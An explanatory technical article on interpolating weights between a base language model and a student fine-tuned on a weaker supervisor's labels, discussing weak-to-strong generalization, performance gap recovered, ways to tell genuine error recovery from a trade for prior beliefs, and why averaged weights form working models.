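# Interpolating weights between a base model and its weak-label fine-tuned version

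## What lies between a base model and a student trained on weak labels?

Weight interpolation creates a neural network by averaging each weight in one network with the corresponding weight in another of the same shape. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Pretraining sets them first by training the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained for any particular task. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using a smaller set of examples with answers, called labels, so that the model does one job well.

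A model fine-tuned on labels from a less capable model or person learns the task along with some of the labeler's mistakes. It still has the same architecture as the base model, so anyone with both models can average their weights in any proportion to get a line of intermediate models. One of these might be more accurate than either endpoint. Or moving back towards the base model might only replace some of the task skill with the answers the base model would have given. Nobody seems to have published accuracy along this line for language models trained on weak labels, so the evidence has to come from related experiments and from calculation.

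### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

The usual way of studying flawed labels comes from a team at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study people supervising a model far more capable than themselves, which nobody can yet do directly. They put a small model in the person's place. For a task with known answers, the procedure goes:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples it has not seen, and keep its answers, right and wrong, as weak labels.
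2. Fine-tune a much larger base model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger base model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task at its best.

Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles, and a private dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They turned the language datasets into yes/no questions and balanced them so that guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Without the split, the supervisor could have memorised the answers to the items it labelled, which would have made the weak labels more accurate than its real ability allowed. On the language tasks, the student was trained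 on the supervisor's probabilities, such as a 60% chance of "yes", rather than on plain yes/no labels.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get the same score. The hope is that the student can do better because the larger model already represents the task well after pretraining, so the weak labels only have to identify the task. In these experiments, students almost always beat their supervisors, though they also imitated some of the supervisors' errors.

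Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

All three quantities are ground-truth accuracies, meaning the share of test items a model gets right by the true labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matches the ceiling. A side experiment on image recognition gives clean numbers. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, scored 56.6%. A student built on DINO, an image model pretrained without any labels, scored 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's answers, and 74.9% with true labels. So the student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.415. (Burns and colleagues trained only a final linear layer here and left the rest of the network frozen, which is much lighter than the full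 fine-tuning in their language experiments.)

PGR can mislead when it compares different students. A smaller DINO model in the same experiment was less accurate, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR, about 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. A narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling also magnifies small differences. In one comparison in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor scores 83.8% and the ceiling is 93.4%, so one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.1. Comparing mixtures along one line is safer because the supervisor and the ceiling are fixed, which makes PGR a linear rescaling of accuracy that peaks at the same mixture. PGR can also be negative near the base model if the base model does worse than the supervisor.

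On language tasks, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On chatbot preferences, students usually recovered only about a tenth. The preference task is still hard. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small Qwen chat model to supervise a base model roughly eight times its size on a similar task. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then searched for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that the agents' best method reached 0.47 on coding and gave no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training set-up. So even a very high PGR can depend heavily on the dataset and the pair of models. Each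 fine-tuning run on the small Qwen pair took under two hours, which suggests that limited compute is not why people haven't evaluated the models between the base and the student.

### The path

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used the same line for image models that had learned from correct labels. Write θ0 for the complete list of the base model's weights and θ1 for the student's. The path is the set of models with weights

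$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Interpolation starts from the base model and adds a fraction α of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the student. At α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.80 to 0.60 becomes 0.70. The same α, called the mixing weight, applies to every weight in the network, so it scales good and bad changes equally. The formula uses no information about which labels were wrong.

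Testing models between the base and the student requires no further training. Averaging two sets of weights takes a few lines of code, and each mixture is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the student. Measuring accuracy at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 takes eleven passes over the test set. Averaging the two models' predictions instead (output mixing) requires running both models on every question. Wortsman and colleagues point out that the two procedures are equivalent when fine-tuning has changed only a final linear layer. If fine-tuning has also changed earlier layers, the two procedures can give different answers.

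Fine-tuning reaches θ1 through many small steps that need not follow the straight interpolation path, so a checkpoint saved halfway through training is generally a different model from θ(0.5). Early stopping and interpolation therefore offer different sets of models to choose from.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs poorly, but it helps if both networks share a starting point, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports no sharp rise in loss (the error in predicting text) between base language models and their post-trained versions.

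At α = 0 the model is still a base model, which continues text, so scoring it on a yes/no question requires a way to turn its output into an answer. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the output layer with a two-way classifier whose starting weights were copied from the base model's output weights for "0" and "1". Before training, the classifier therefore compares the model's scores for "0" and "1" as the next token, which is sensible if the prompt asks for a 0 or a 1. For the chatbot preferences, they started from the output weights of an arbitrary token, so the untrained score has no particular meaning. If accuracy rose as α increased from 0, part of the rise would only reflect the output layer adjusting to the task. The choice of prompt matters for a similar reason, since a badly worded question can understate the base model's ability.

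### Recovery or trade

There are two hypotheses about the models between these endpoints. Under the recovery hypothesis, the fine-tuning change contains both task skill and the supervisor's errors, and keeping part of the change keeps mostly the task skill. Accuracy then peaks at a mixing weight strictly between 0 and 1, where the mixture beats both endpoints. Under the trade hypothesis, keeping less of the change reduces the task skill and the errors together, and the base model's priors (the answers it favoured before fine-tuning) take their place, so no mixture beats the better endpoint.

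Errors can fade faster than skill even though α scales every weight change equally, because accuracy counts answers, and an answer flips only when the model's score for it crosses zero. The following example uses two test items with invented numbers, where a positive score means a correct answer. It assumes that scores change linearly with α, which is exact for a linear classifier but only an approximation, perhaps a poor one, for a deep network.

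| | Item A: fine-tuning corrects the answer | Item B: fine-tuning spoils the answer | Correct at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model slightly wrong on A, firmly right on B | −1 to +3 | +3 to −1 | both |
| Equal margins | −2 to +2 | +2 to −2 | both items tied |
| Base model firmly wrong on A, barely right on B | −3 to +1 | +1 to −3 | neither |

In every row, the base model gets only item B right and the student gets only item A right. The top row shows recovery, because item A becomes right at α = 0.25 and item B doesn't become wrong until α = 0.75, so every mixture in between gets both right. With equal margins, both items change at the same point, and accuracy never rises above that of the two models. In the bottom row, item B becomes wrong at 0.25 and item A doesn't become right until 0.75, so the mixtures in between get both wrong and do worse than either model. The last two rows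 are both trades, because no mixture gets both items right. The rows differ in the base model's margin for the right answer on item B, where the supervisor was wrong, relative to its margin for a wrong answer on item A, where the supervisor was right.

Some theory supports each hypothesis. In the mathematical model of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), training on weak labels gives the student the feature that the task needs, while the student keeps its earlier knowledge of other tasks. Its error has a floor that depends partly on the weak model. This closely resembles "the task plus some errors". But the theorem describes the fully trained student, so it doesn't imply that applying half of the weight change would give less error.

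*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less encouraging result. In its framework, the source data behind the base model and the weak labels are both biased, and mixing them generally cannot give a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the truth as the data grow. But the paper mixes data rather than weights, and consistency is a much stricter requirement than outperforming both the base model and the student trained on weak labels. For example, if one estimate is 2 too high and another is 1 too low, their average is 0.5 too high, which is closer to the truth than either estimate.

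The base model can also be more accurate than the student. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students of much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the same model without fine-tuning. Moving the weights from such a student back toward the base model could raise accuracy simply because the base model was better, so a mixture has to beat both models before the result is evidence that mixing helps. Distinguishing recovery from a trade also requires tracking which answers change along the path, as well as how many are right.

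### When nobody can check the labels

The question matters most on tasks where the true labels are missing. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could still label such code as safe or unsafe, but some of their labels would be wrong and they would not know which. If recovery holds, a developer who has kept the base model could undo part of the damage without collecting new labels. If there is only a trade, interpolation replaces the reviewers' mistakes with whatever the base model learned from its pretraining text, and the developer has no true labels to tell the two cases apart.

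For this reason, the experiments use tasks with known answers. The researchers don't train the student on the true labels, but use them to measure accuracy and to train the ceiling model. They could do neither in the situation they care about.

The substitution has a drawback that partly concerns the base model. Burns and colleagues warn that many of the test questions, or similar ones, may have appeared in their base models' pretraining data, because people discuss such things online. That advantage makes moving back toward the base model look more useful than it would be on a question no human has answered. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, including their errors, whereas today's students have had no comparable practice at imitating small models. If the supervisors were people, some of their mistakes might therefore already be in the base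 model, which learned from human writing, and no choice of α would remove them.

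## How can recovered truth be told apart from a trade of skill for prior belief?

With true labels for a test set, an experimenter can measure accuracy along the path and see whether it peaks between the ends. Finding out why it peaks also requires the weak supervisor's answers to the same test items, which Burns and colleagues saved. With both, the experimenter can count a mixture's gains and losses separately on the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong.

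### Splitting accuracy by the supervisor's mistakes

Let q be the supervisor's accuracy on the test items. Among the items the supervisor got right, let R(α) be the share on which the model at mixing weight α gives the supervisor's answer. Let W(α) be the same share among the items the supervisor got wrong. On a yes/no task, a model is right whenever it agrees with a supervisor who is right. It is also right whenever it disagrees with a supervisor who is wrong, because only one other answer remains. So

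$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = q\,R(\alpha) + (1-q)\,\bigl(1 - W(\alpha)\bigr).$$

This follows from the definitions and holds for any model. A perfect copy of the supervisor has R = W = 1 and accuracy q, so its PGR is 0. A model that is always correct has R = 1 and W = 0. For tasks with more than two possible answers, such as choosing a chess move, the formula needs the model's accuracy on the examples the supervisor gets wrong in place of 1 − W, because a model can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move.

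Subtracting q from both sides gives the model's lead over its supervisor:

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) - q = (1-q)\,\bigl(1-W(\alpha)\bigr) - q\,\bigl(1-R(\alpha)\bigr).$$

The first term is the share of all items on which the model overrules a mistake, and the second is the share on which it overrules a correct answer. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) links a student's gain over its supervisor to how much the two disagree. For yes/no accuracy, the gain equals the rate of disagreement if the student disagrees only where the supervisor is wrong. Each time it disagrees where the supervisor is right, it gets that item wrong. Total disagreement is therefore a poor guide to accuracy along the interpolation path, since moving back toward the base model will usually increase both kinds of disagreement.

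*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the puzzling example of a model with 60% accuracy that learns from a 70% accurate supervisor and ends up at 75%. It attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. To illustrate with invented agreement rates, suppose the base model has R = 0.60 and W = 0.40, which gives 0.42 + 0.18 = 60%. Training raises R to 0.90 and W to 0.60, which gives 0.63 + 0.12 = 75%. The student gains 21 points by matching more of the supervisor's correct labels and loses 6 by copying more of its mistakes. Recovery would mean regaining more points from the 6 than are lost from the 21.

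### How much faster the mistakes must go

Compare the student with a mixture partway back. Write ΔR = R(1) − R(α) for the fall in agreement where the supervisor was right, and ΔW = W(1) − W(α) for the fall where it was wrong. The mixture's accuracy differs from the student's by (1 − q)ΔW − qΔR, so stepping back helps when

$$\Delta W > \frac{q}{1-q}\,\Delta R.$$

For an 80% accurate supervisor, W must fall more than four times as fast as R for interpolation to raise accuracy. Out of 1,000 items, the supervisor gets 800 right and 200 wrong, so a one-point fall in R loses 8 correct answers, while a one-point fall in W gains only 2. The factor is 1.5 for a 60% accurate supervisor and 9 for a 90% accurate one, because a more accurate supervisor leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

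This inequality only compares the mixture with the student. The mixture must also beat the base model, which requires q(R(α) − R(0)) to exceed (1 − q)(W(α) − W(0)). That is, relative to the base model, the mixture must gain more correct answers than mistakes.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 yes/no items and a supervisor that is 80% accurate, including two possible outcomes for a mixture at α = 0.7.

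| Model | R | W | Correct where supervisor was right (of 800) | Correct where supervisor was wrong (of 200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.30 | 600 | 140 | 74.0% |
| Student | 0.95 | 0.60 | 760 | 80 | 84.0% |
| Mixture, recovery | 0.93 | 0.45 | 744 | 110 | 85.4% |
| Mixture, trade | 0.90 | 0.45 | 720 | 110 | 83.0% |

Both mixtures drop 30 of the mistakes that the student copied. The first loses 16 correct answers, and W falls 7.5 times as fast as R. The second loses 40, and W falls only three times as fast as R. If no other mixing weight gives more than 84%, the second path is a trade of skill for prior belief. Reporting only that agreement with the supervisor's mistakes fell from 60% to 45% would not distinguish the two outcomes.

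R and W are totals, so they can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between pairs of separately trained image classifiers after reordering the neurons of one to match the other. In networks 16 times the standard width, moving 10% of the way from one network to the other corrected about 60 of the first network's answers on 10,000 test images and made about 40 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of only about 20.

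They also checked where the corrections came from. On the roughly 60 corrected images, the mixture's answer matched the farther network's first choice about 41 times and an unrelated network's about 39 times, so there is little sign that the mixture inherited the farther network's particular answers. The same check would be useful here. If an unrelated model of similar accuracy is right on the corrected items just as often as the base model is, then the base model's knowledge is a weak explanation for any gain from stepping back.

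### What a mixture has to beat

The obvious comparison is with the better endpoint, the student's 84.0% in the example. A mixture has to exceed this to count as an interior peak.

Wortsman and colleagues also compare their mixtures with a straight line between the two end accuracies:

$$L(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{Acc}(0) + \alpha\,\text{Acc}(1).$$

At α = 0.7 in the example, the line is at 0.3 × 74.0 + 0.7 × 84.0 = 81.0%. Answering each question with the student with probability 0.7, and with the base model otherwise, always gives this score on average without averaging any weights. Compared with the student alone, this lowers W from 0.60 to 0.51 and R from 0.95 to 0.89 on average, so even picking a model at random removes some of the supervisor's mistakes. W and R fall in a fixed ratio, which makes the straight line a good picture of a pure trade.

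But mixtures can beat the line without any of them beating the student. The 83.0% mixture beats the line by two points, yet a developer who wanted the most accurate model would still choose the student. Beating the line means that averaging weights is a better compromise than picking between the two models at random, which is a much weaker claim than recovery. The two tests are equivalent only when the base model and the student are equally accurate. The larger the accuracy gap between them, the further a mixture can rise above the line and still be less accurate than the student.

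If there is a peak, mixing the two models' outputs at the same α helps explain it. If averaging their predictions also gives 85.4%, the gain probably comes from combining models that make different mistakes, and averaging their weights just achieves it while running one model instead of two. If only the weight mixture peaks, the explanation has to involve what averaging does inside the network.

Results for other pairs of models vary. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports almost identical curves from weight mixing and output mixing for controlling the properties of generated text. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) compares the two methods for an old model and its updated version, and reports similar results in one scenario and slightly better results from output mixing in the other.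 Kiss and colleagues found a clearer gap. Their individual networks averaged about 94.95% accuracy, weight mixing reached 95.16% and output mixing reached 95.79%, so weight mixing improved accuracy by only about a quarter as much as output mixing. Their networks had separate random starting points, unlike a base model and its student, so the gap may be smaller on the path considered here. None of these experiments used weak labels, so an experimenter would have to measure both curves.

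A description of output mixing should also state whether it averages probabilities or raw scores, because the two can give different answers. Suppose α = 0.8, the student gives "yes" a 30% chance and the base model gives it 99%. The weighted average probability is about 44%, so the answer is "no". The weighted average of the log-odds is slightly positive, so the answer is "yes". The results differ because a very confident model has more influence on the log-odds scale.

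Averaging can evidently help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels, since Kiss and colleagues got interior peaks from networks that had both learned from ordinary image labels, with no weak supervisor. To check for this, an experimenter could also trace a path from the base model to the strong ceiling, which learned the task from true labels. A similar peak on both paths would suggest a general benefit of averaging. If the peak appeared only on the weak-label path, and W fell fast enough to account for it, that would be much better evidence that the mixture had dropped the supervisor's mistakes.

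### Gains that only look like recovery

**A better cut-off.** A yes/no classifier answers "yes" when its score for an item passes a cut-off. A student can rank the items well but answer "yes" too often. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 500 of the 1,000 items, and the student gets 475 of those right but only 365 of the others, for 84.0% in total. Raising its cut-off slightly might change these counts to 440 and 420, or 86.0%. That is higher than the mixture's 85.4%, without using the base model.

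Interpolating back toward a base model that favors "no" could shift the scores in the same way. The accuracy decomposition would not distinguish this shift from recovery. If most of the supervisor's mistakes were false "yes" answers, moving the cut-off would lower W and barely change R, as recovery would.

The experimenter can correct for this by recalibrating every model on the path, including both ends, choosing each model's cut-off on separate labelled data. Alternatively, the experimenter can report ranking accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. Ranking accuracy doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. A peak that remains under either control has some cause beyond a shifted cut-off.

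There is some evidence that cut-offs matter in weak-label training. In one of their methods, Burns and colleagues trained the student partly on its own yes/no answers, with the cut-off set so that exactly half of each batch was "yes". This balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it significantly improved results in a few. They used it to make training targets, so it isn't a control on their test scores. The chatbot preference task is less exposed to the problem because the model scores two replies separately and the reply with the higher score is chosen, so a constant added to both scores cancels out.

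The better-end test can mislead if a badly worded question leads the base model (α = 0) to answer in the wrong format and score too low. Adding a small part of the fine-tuning change might fix the format while leaving most of the base model's knowledge intact. The mixture would then beat the measured scores at both ends, even though it might know no more than the base model.

A simple check is to give the base model a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the question. If the base model in the example scores 74% on the bare question but 87% after five solved examples, the 85.4% mixture no longer beats the better endpoint. Burns and colleagues compared bare prompts, five-shot prompts and fine-tuning on seven language tasks, using true labels for the examples and the fine-tuning. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models five-shot prompting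 was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. A bare prompt could therefore give much too low a baseline for a large base model.

The solved examples in the base model's prompt can have true labels or weak labels. True labels give the base model a little information that the student never had, which makes the test stricter. Weak labels keep the source of supervision the same, but Burns and colleagues found that they gave lower accuracy than true labels. Reporting both would show how much the result depends on this choice.

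The fine-tuned student can also be the model that has trouble with the question format. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) concerns NatureLM-audio, a model fine-tuned for animal sounds that had lost much of its ability to follow instructions. The researchers interpolated its weights back toward the original chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to restore that ability. Such a gain is useful, but it can come from a regained ability to follow the question rather than from unlearning errors. Comparing the model's scores for the two permitted answers, instead of grading freely generated text, removes one source of confusion. Testing several wordings of the question would expose some of the others.

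Picking the best mixing weight on the test set can exaggerate the gain from interpolation. Every accuracy measurement contains some random error, and the highest of eleven is likely to be an overestimate. If the candidates include the base and fine-tuned models, the best score can't be lower than either of theirs, so the apparent gain is never negative.

Kiss and colleagues measured this effect directly. They moved networks toward random points in weight space, where there was nothing useful to find. With a mixing coefficient fixed in advance, the accuracy of networks 16 times the standard width changed by an average of −0.002 percentage points. When they picked the best coefficient on the test set, the average became a gain of 0.031 points. For pairs of trained networks whose neurons they had not matched up, picking the coefficient this way turned a loss of 0.073 points into a gain of 0.056.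 These amounts are small, but the test set had 10,000 images, and smaller test sets are noisier.

The worked example shows how noisy the comparison can be. The 85.4% mixture beats the student by 14 items out of 1,000, with at least 30 answers corrected and at least 16 spoiled. If only those 46 answers changed, and each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the net result would typically differ from zero by about √46, or roughly 7 items. So the gain is about two standard deviations even if the experimenter chose α = 0.7 beforehand. It is weaker evidence as the best of nine intermediate mixtures, and weaker still if many more answers changed in both directions. With ten times as many items and the same rates, the gain would be more than six standard deviations.

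The control is to choose α on one set of labelled items and report accuracy on another, as Kiss and colleagues did when they tuned a method that mixes both weights and outputs. Fixing α in advance also works. Wortsman and colleagues report results at α = 0.5 and at an "optimal" α, which they chose to maximise the same accuracy they report, so the results at 0.5 are the safer evidence. Early stopping has the same problem, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their best test scores during training may be slightly too high.

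The two sets also need to come from different questions. When Burns and colleagues divided their data between the supervisor and the student, they kept all the yes/no items made from one multiple-choice question on the same side. The split used to choose α should do the same, since otherwise the second set would include other answers to questions already used to choose α.

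## Why do averaged weights give a working model at all?

All of these tests assume that the mixtures are working models. Averages of unrelated networks usually aren't, partly because two networks can do the same job with their parts arranged differently.

### Swapped units

The hidden units of a neural network are arranged in layers, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Song and Zheng (2026) count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

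The following toy network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its incoming weight, sets the result to 0 if it is negative, and then multiplies it by its outgoing weight.

| | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, −1 | +1, +1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | always 0 |

A and B both compute x, but their units are swapped, so averaging their weights gives a network whose output doesn't depend on x. Averaging their outputs gives x. The result of averaging outputs depends only on what the two networks compute, while the result of averaging weights also depends on how each network arranges its units.

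Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem. Each unit in the student began as the unit in the same position in the base model, and if training moves the weights only a little, the unit probably still computes something similar.

### Barriers

Averaging can fail even when two networks start from the same weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on the same images in different random orders, then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. When they made the copies before any training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a very small one that recognised handwritten digits.

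They then tried copying the networks later in training. Two copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, averaged well if the split came after only 3% of training. The larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. For two of the smaller networks, they also trained the copies for a full-length run after the split and got the same results, so the shorter remaining training wasn't the explanation. The starting point evidently needs some training before the split, which a pretrained language model already has.

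Frankle and colleagues define the barrier as the highest error on the straight line between two networks' weights, minus the average error of the two networks. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero (they allowed up to two percentage points). Replacing error with loss gives the loss barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names networks that share early training and networks whose units have been reordered to match as two common settings for this property.

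Averaging the two end errors makes sense for two copies of similar quality, but not for a base model and its student. Suppose the base model has 26% error and the student 16%. Their average is 21%, so the formula gives a barrier of at least five points even if error falls steadily all the way. Song and Zheng subtract the worse end instead, which has the opposite fault: a midpoint with 25% error would pass. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* suits this path better. That 2025 paper measures the largest rise above a straight line between the two end losses. Writing ℓ for loss,

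$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\bigl[\ell(\theta(\alpha)) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_0) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_1)\bigr].$$

A barrier of zero doesn't imply recovery, only that no mixture does worse than the straight line.

### Fine-tuned models

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it separately for several tasks, including recognising quick drawings and diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between two versions fine-tuned for the same task, and some mixtures performed slightly better than either version. Pairs of models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights.

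The weights of the fine-tuned pairs were also much closer together. On one set of photographs, they were about 193 apart, compared with 815 for the pairs trained from scratch. A fine-tuned network was about 165 from the pretrained one.

Distance matters because it limits how high a barrier can be. If K is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, then

$$\ell(\theta(\alpha)) \le (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\ell(\theta_1) + \frac{K}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

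Song and Zheng state the bound for the midpoint between two models that have each roughly finished training on the task. The proof needs only smoothness, so the bound also covers a base model that hasn't learned the task yet. Halving the distance between the two models divides the largest possible barrier by four. K may be enormous for a language model, so the formula is more useful for explaining this trend than for predicting the barrier's size.

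Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated whole networks between one fine-tuned model and another, so their experiment doesn't directly test a path back to the base model. *Thinking at the Right Size* comes closer, reporting low loss along the lines between base and post-trained language models. It also tests whether weight changes carry over from one model to another. The researchers removed about half the layers of a base Qwen model, retrained what was left, and added the resulting weight change to similarly shortened versions of three post-trained models. On mathematics, this worked about as well as retraining each shortened model separately.

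*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) interpolates between the base and fine-tuned weights of a very small language model, fine-tuned on ordinary training data. The base model, the fine-tuned model and four mixtures all averaged between 41.3% and 41.5% over six tasks. No mixture collapsed, but fine-tuning itself had barely changed the score. None of these language-model experiments used labels from a weak supervisor.

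### When mixing weights is almost the same as mixing scores

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a short calculation predicts what the mixtures will do. Let f(θ; x) be the raw score that a model with weights θ gives an answer to question x, before any conversion to a probability, and let Δ = θ1 − θ0. For a small enough change,

$$f(\theta_0+\alpha\Delta;x) \approx f(\theta_0;x) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0;x)\cdot\Delta.$$

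The gradient ∇f lists how quickly the score responds to each weight, and the dot product adds up the effects of all the weight changes. Setting α = 1 shows that this sum is about f(θ1; x) − f(θ0; x). Substituting it back gives

$$f(\theta(\alpha);x) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0;x) + \alpha\,f(\theta_1;x).$$

So the mixture behaves almost exactly like output mixing with raw scores. The network can still respond to the question in a highly nonlinear way, as long as its response to the weight change is close to linear. For a language model predicting the next word, mixing raw scores makes each word's probability proportional to

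$$p_0^{\,1-\alpha}\,p_1^{\,\alpha},$$

where p0 and p1 are the probabilities from the base model and the student. A word that either model considers nearly impossible therefore stays unlikely over much of the path.

In this regime, if performance peaks at an intermediate mix of the two models' weights, it should also peak at an intermediate mix of their raw scores. Averaging the weights would still take less compute, but it wouldn't affect the supervisor's errors any differently than mixing the scores would.

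Anything special comes from curvature, which the approximation leaves out. Adding the next term gives

$$f(\theta(\alpha);x) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0;x) + \alpha\,f(\theta_1;x) - \tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,c(x), \qquad c(x)=\Delta^{\top}\nabla^2 f(\theta_0;x)\,\Delta.$$

Here c(x) measures how much the score bends along the path. It includes interactions between changes in different layers, and its size grows with the square of the weight change. Curvature can create or remove a recovery. Take the earlier example in which the score for the right answer rises from −1 to +3 on item A and falls from +3 to −1 on item B, and give both items the same curvature:

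| Curvature c | A becomes right at α = | B becomes wrong at α = | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| −8 | 0.13 | 0.87 | between 0.13 and 0.87 |

The ends are identical in all three rows, so an experimenter can't tell which row applies from the base model's and student's scores alone. It helps to also measure each item's score at α = 0.5 and subtract the average of its two end scores. If the second-order formula holds, the difference is −c/8. This needs no true labels.

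There is little evidence on how closely real language models follow the linear formula. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compared the probabilities that 36 weight mixtures of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model, gave to a fixed set of texts. The mixtures formed a grid in weight space, and they also formed a continuous grid in a two-dimensional map of those probabilities. This rules out sudden jumps at the scale examined, but it doesn't show that the probabilities follow the linear formula, because a continuous grid can still be curved.

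### Long training and high learning rates

Training for longer or with a higher learning rate usually moves the student further from the base model, which should make the approximation worse. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) studied lines from random starting weights to trained networks. Loss consistently fell all the way along the line for networks that had moved a short distance, and was more likely to rise somewhere for those that had moved further.

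Distance alone, however, doesn't reliably predict whether a barrier will appear. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) reports a counterexample with ResNet-18, another image classifier. The researchers trained it at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and only 0.01 produced a barrier, even though the weights travel furthest at 0.1. The network with the barrier also had the highest test accuracy, so a barrier doesn't imply that the student performs poorly.

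In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) ran the most direct test of training length for fine-tuned language models. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models of up to 4 billion parameters into specialists in mathematics, code and three other areas. They continued training to five times the length that gave the lowest loss on held-out data. The average barrier between pairs of specialists rose throughout but stayed below 0.35, which they call moderate. If their loss is the usual natural-log loss per token, a rise of 0.35 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 30%.

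Meanwhile, the accuracy of an equal average of all five specialists fell by 14 to 23 points. Combining five specialists is harder than mixing one student with its base, so the drop may not be the same size in the simpler case. But the result shows that accuracy can fall a lot even when the barrier is tolerable. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for this in models merged across tasks. Its error bound contains a penalty that grows with the number of fine-tuning steps and with the square of the learning rate.

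We therefore need to check separately whether the path from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights is smooth for a student trained for many passes over weak labels, because results from a lightly trained student wouldn't settle this.

### Adapters and new output layers

Many developers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, as Kozodoi and colleagues did. The adapter leaves an original weight matrix W0 frozen and learns a change sBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Merging the adapter into the model gives W1 = W0 + sBA, so

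$$(1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,W_1 = W_0 + \alpha\,sBA.$$

Multiplying the adapter's update by α therefore follows the interpolation path exactly, and a developer can do it by changing one number. Multiplying both B and A by α instead scales the update by α², so an intended half becomes a quarter. Averaging B and A separately with their starting values also generally gives weights off that path. Adapter software often has a setting called "alpha", but it helps to set s and isn't the mixing weight. The equation covers only the weights inside the adapter, so any other weights changed in training need interpolating too.

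The most common example of such weights is a new classification head, an output layer added for the task. If the head starts with random weights, the model at α = 0 will usually score near chance however useful its pretrained features are, which can make the base end of the path almost meaningless. Neyshabur and colleagues used a random final layer, so on their tasks with 345 classes the pretrained network would have scored about 0.3% before fine-tuning.

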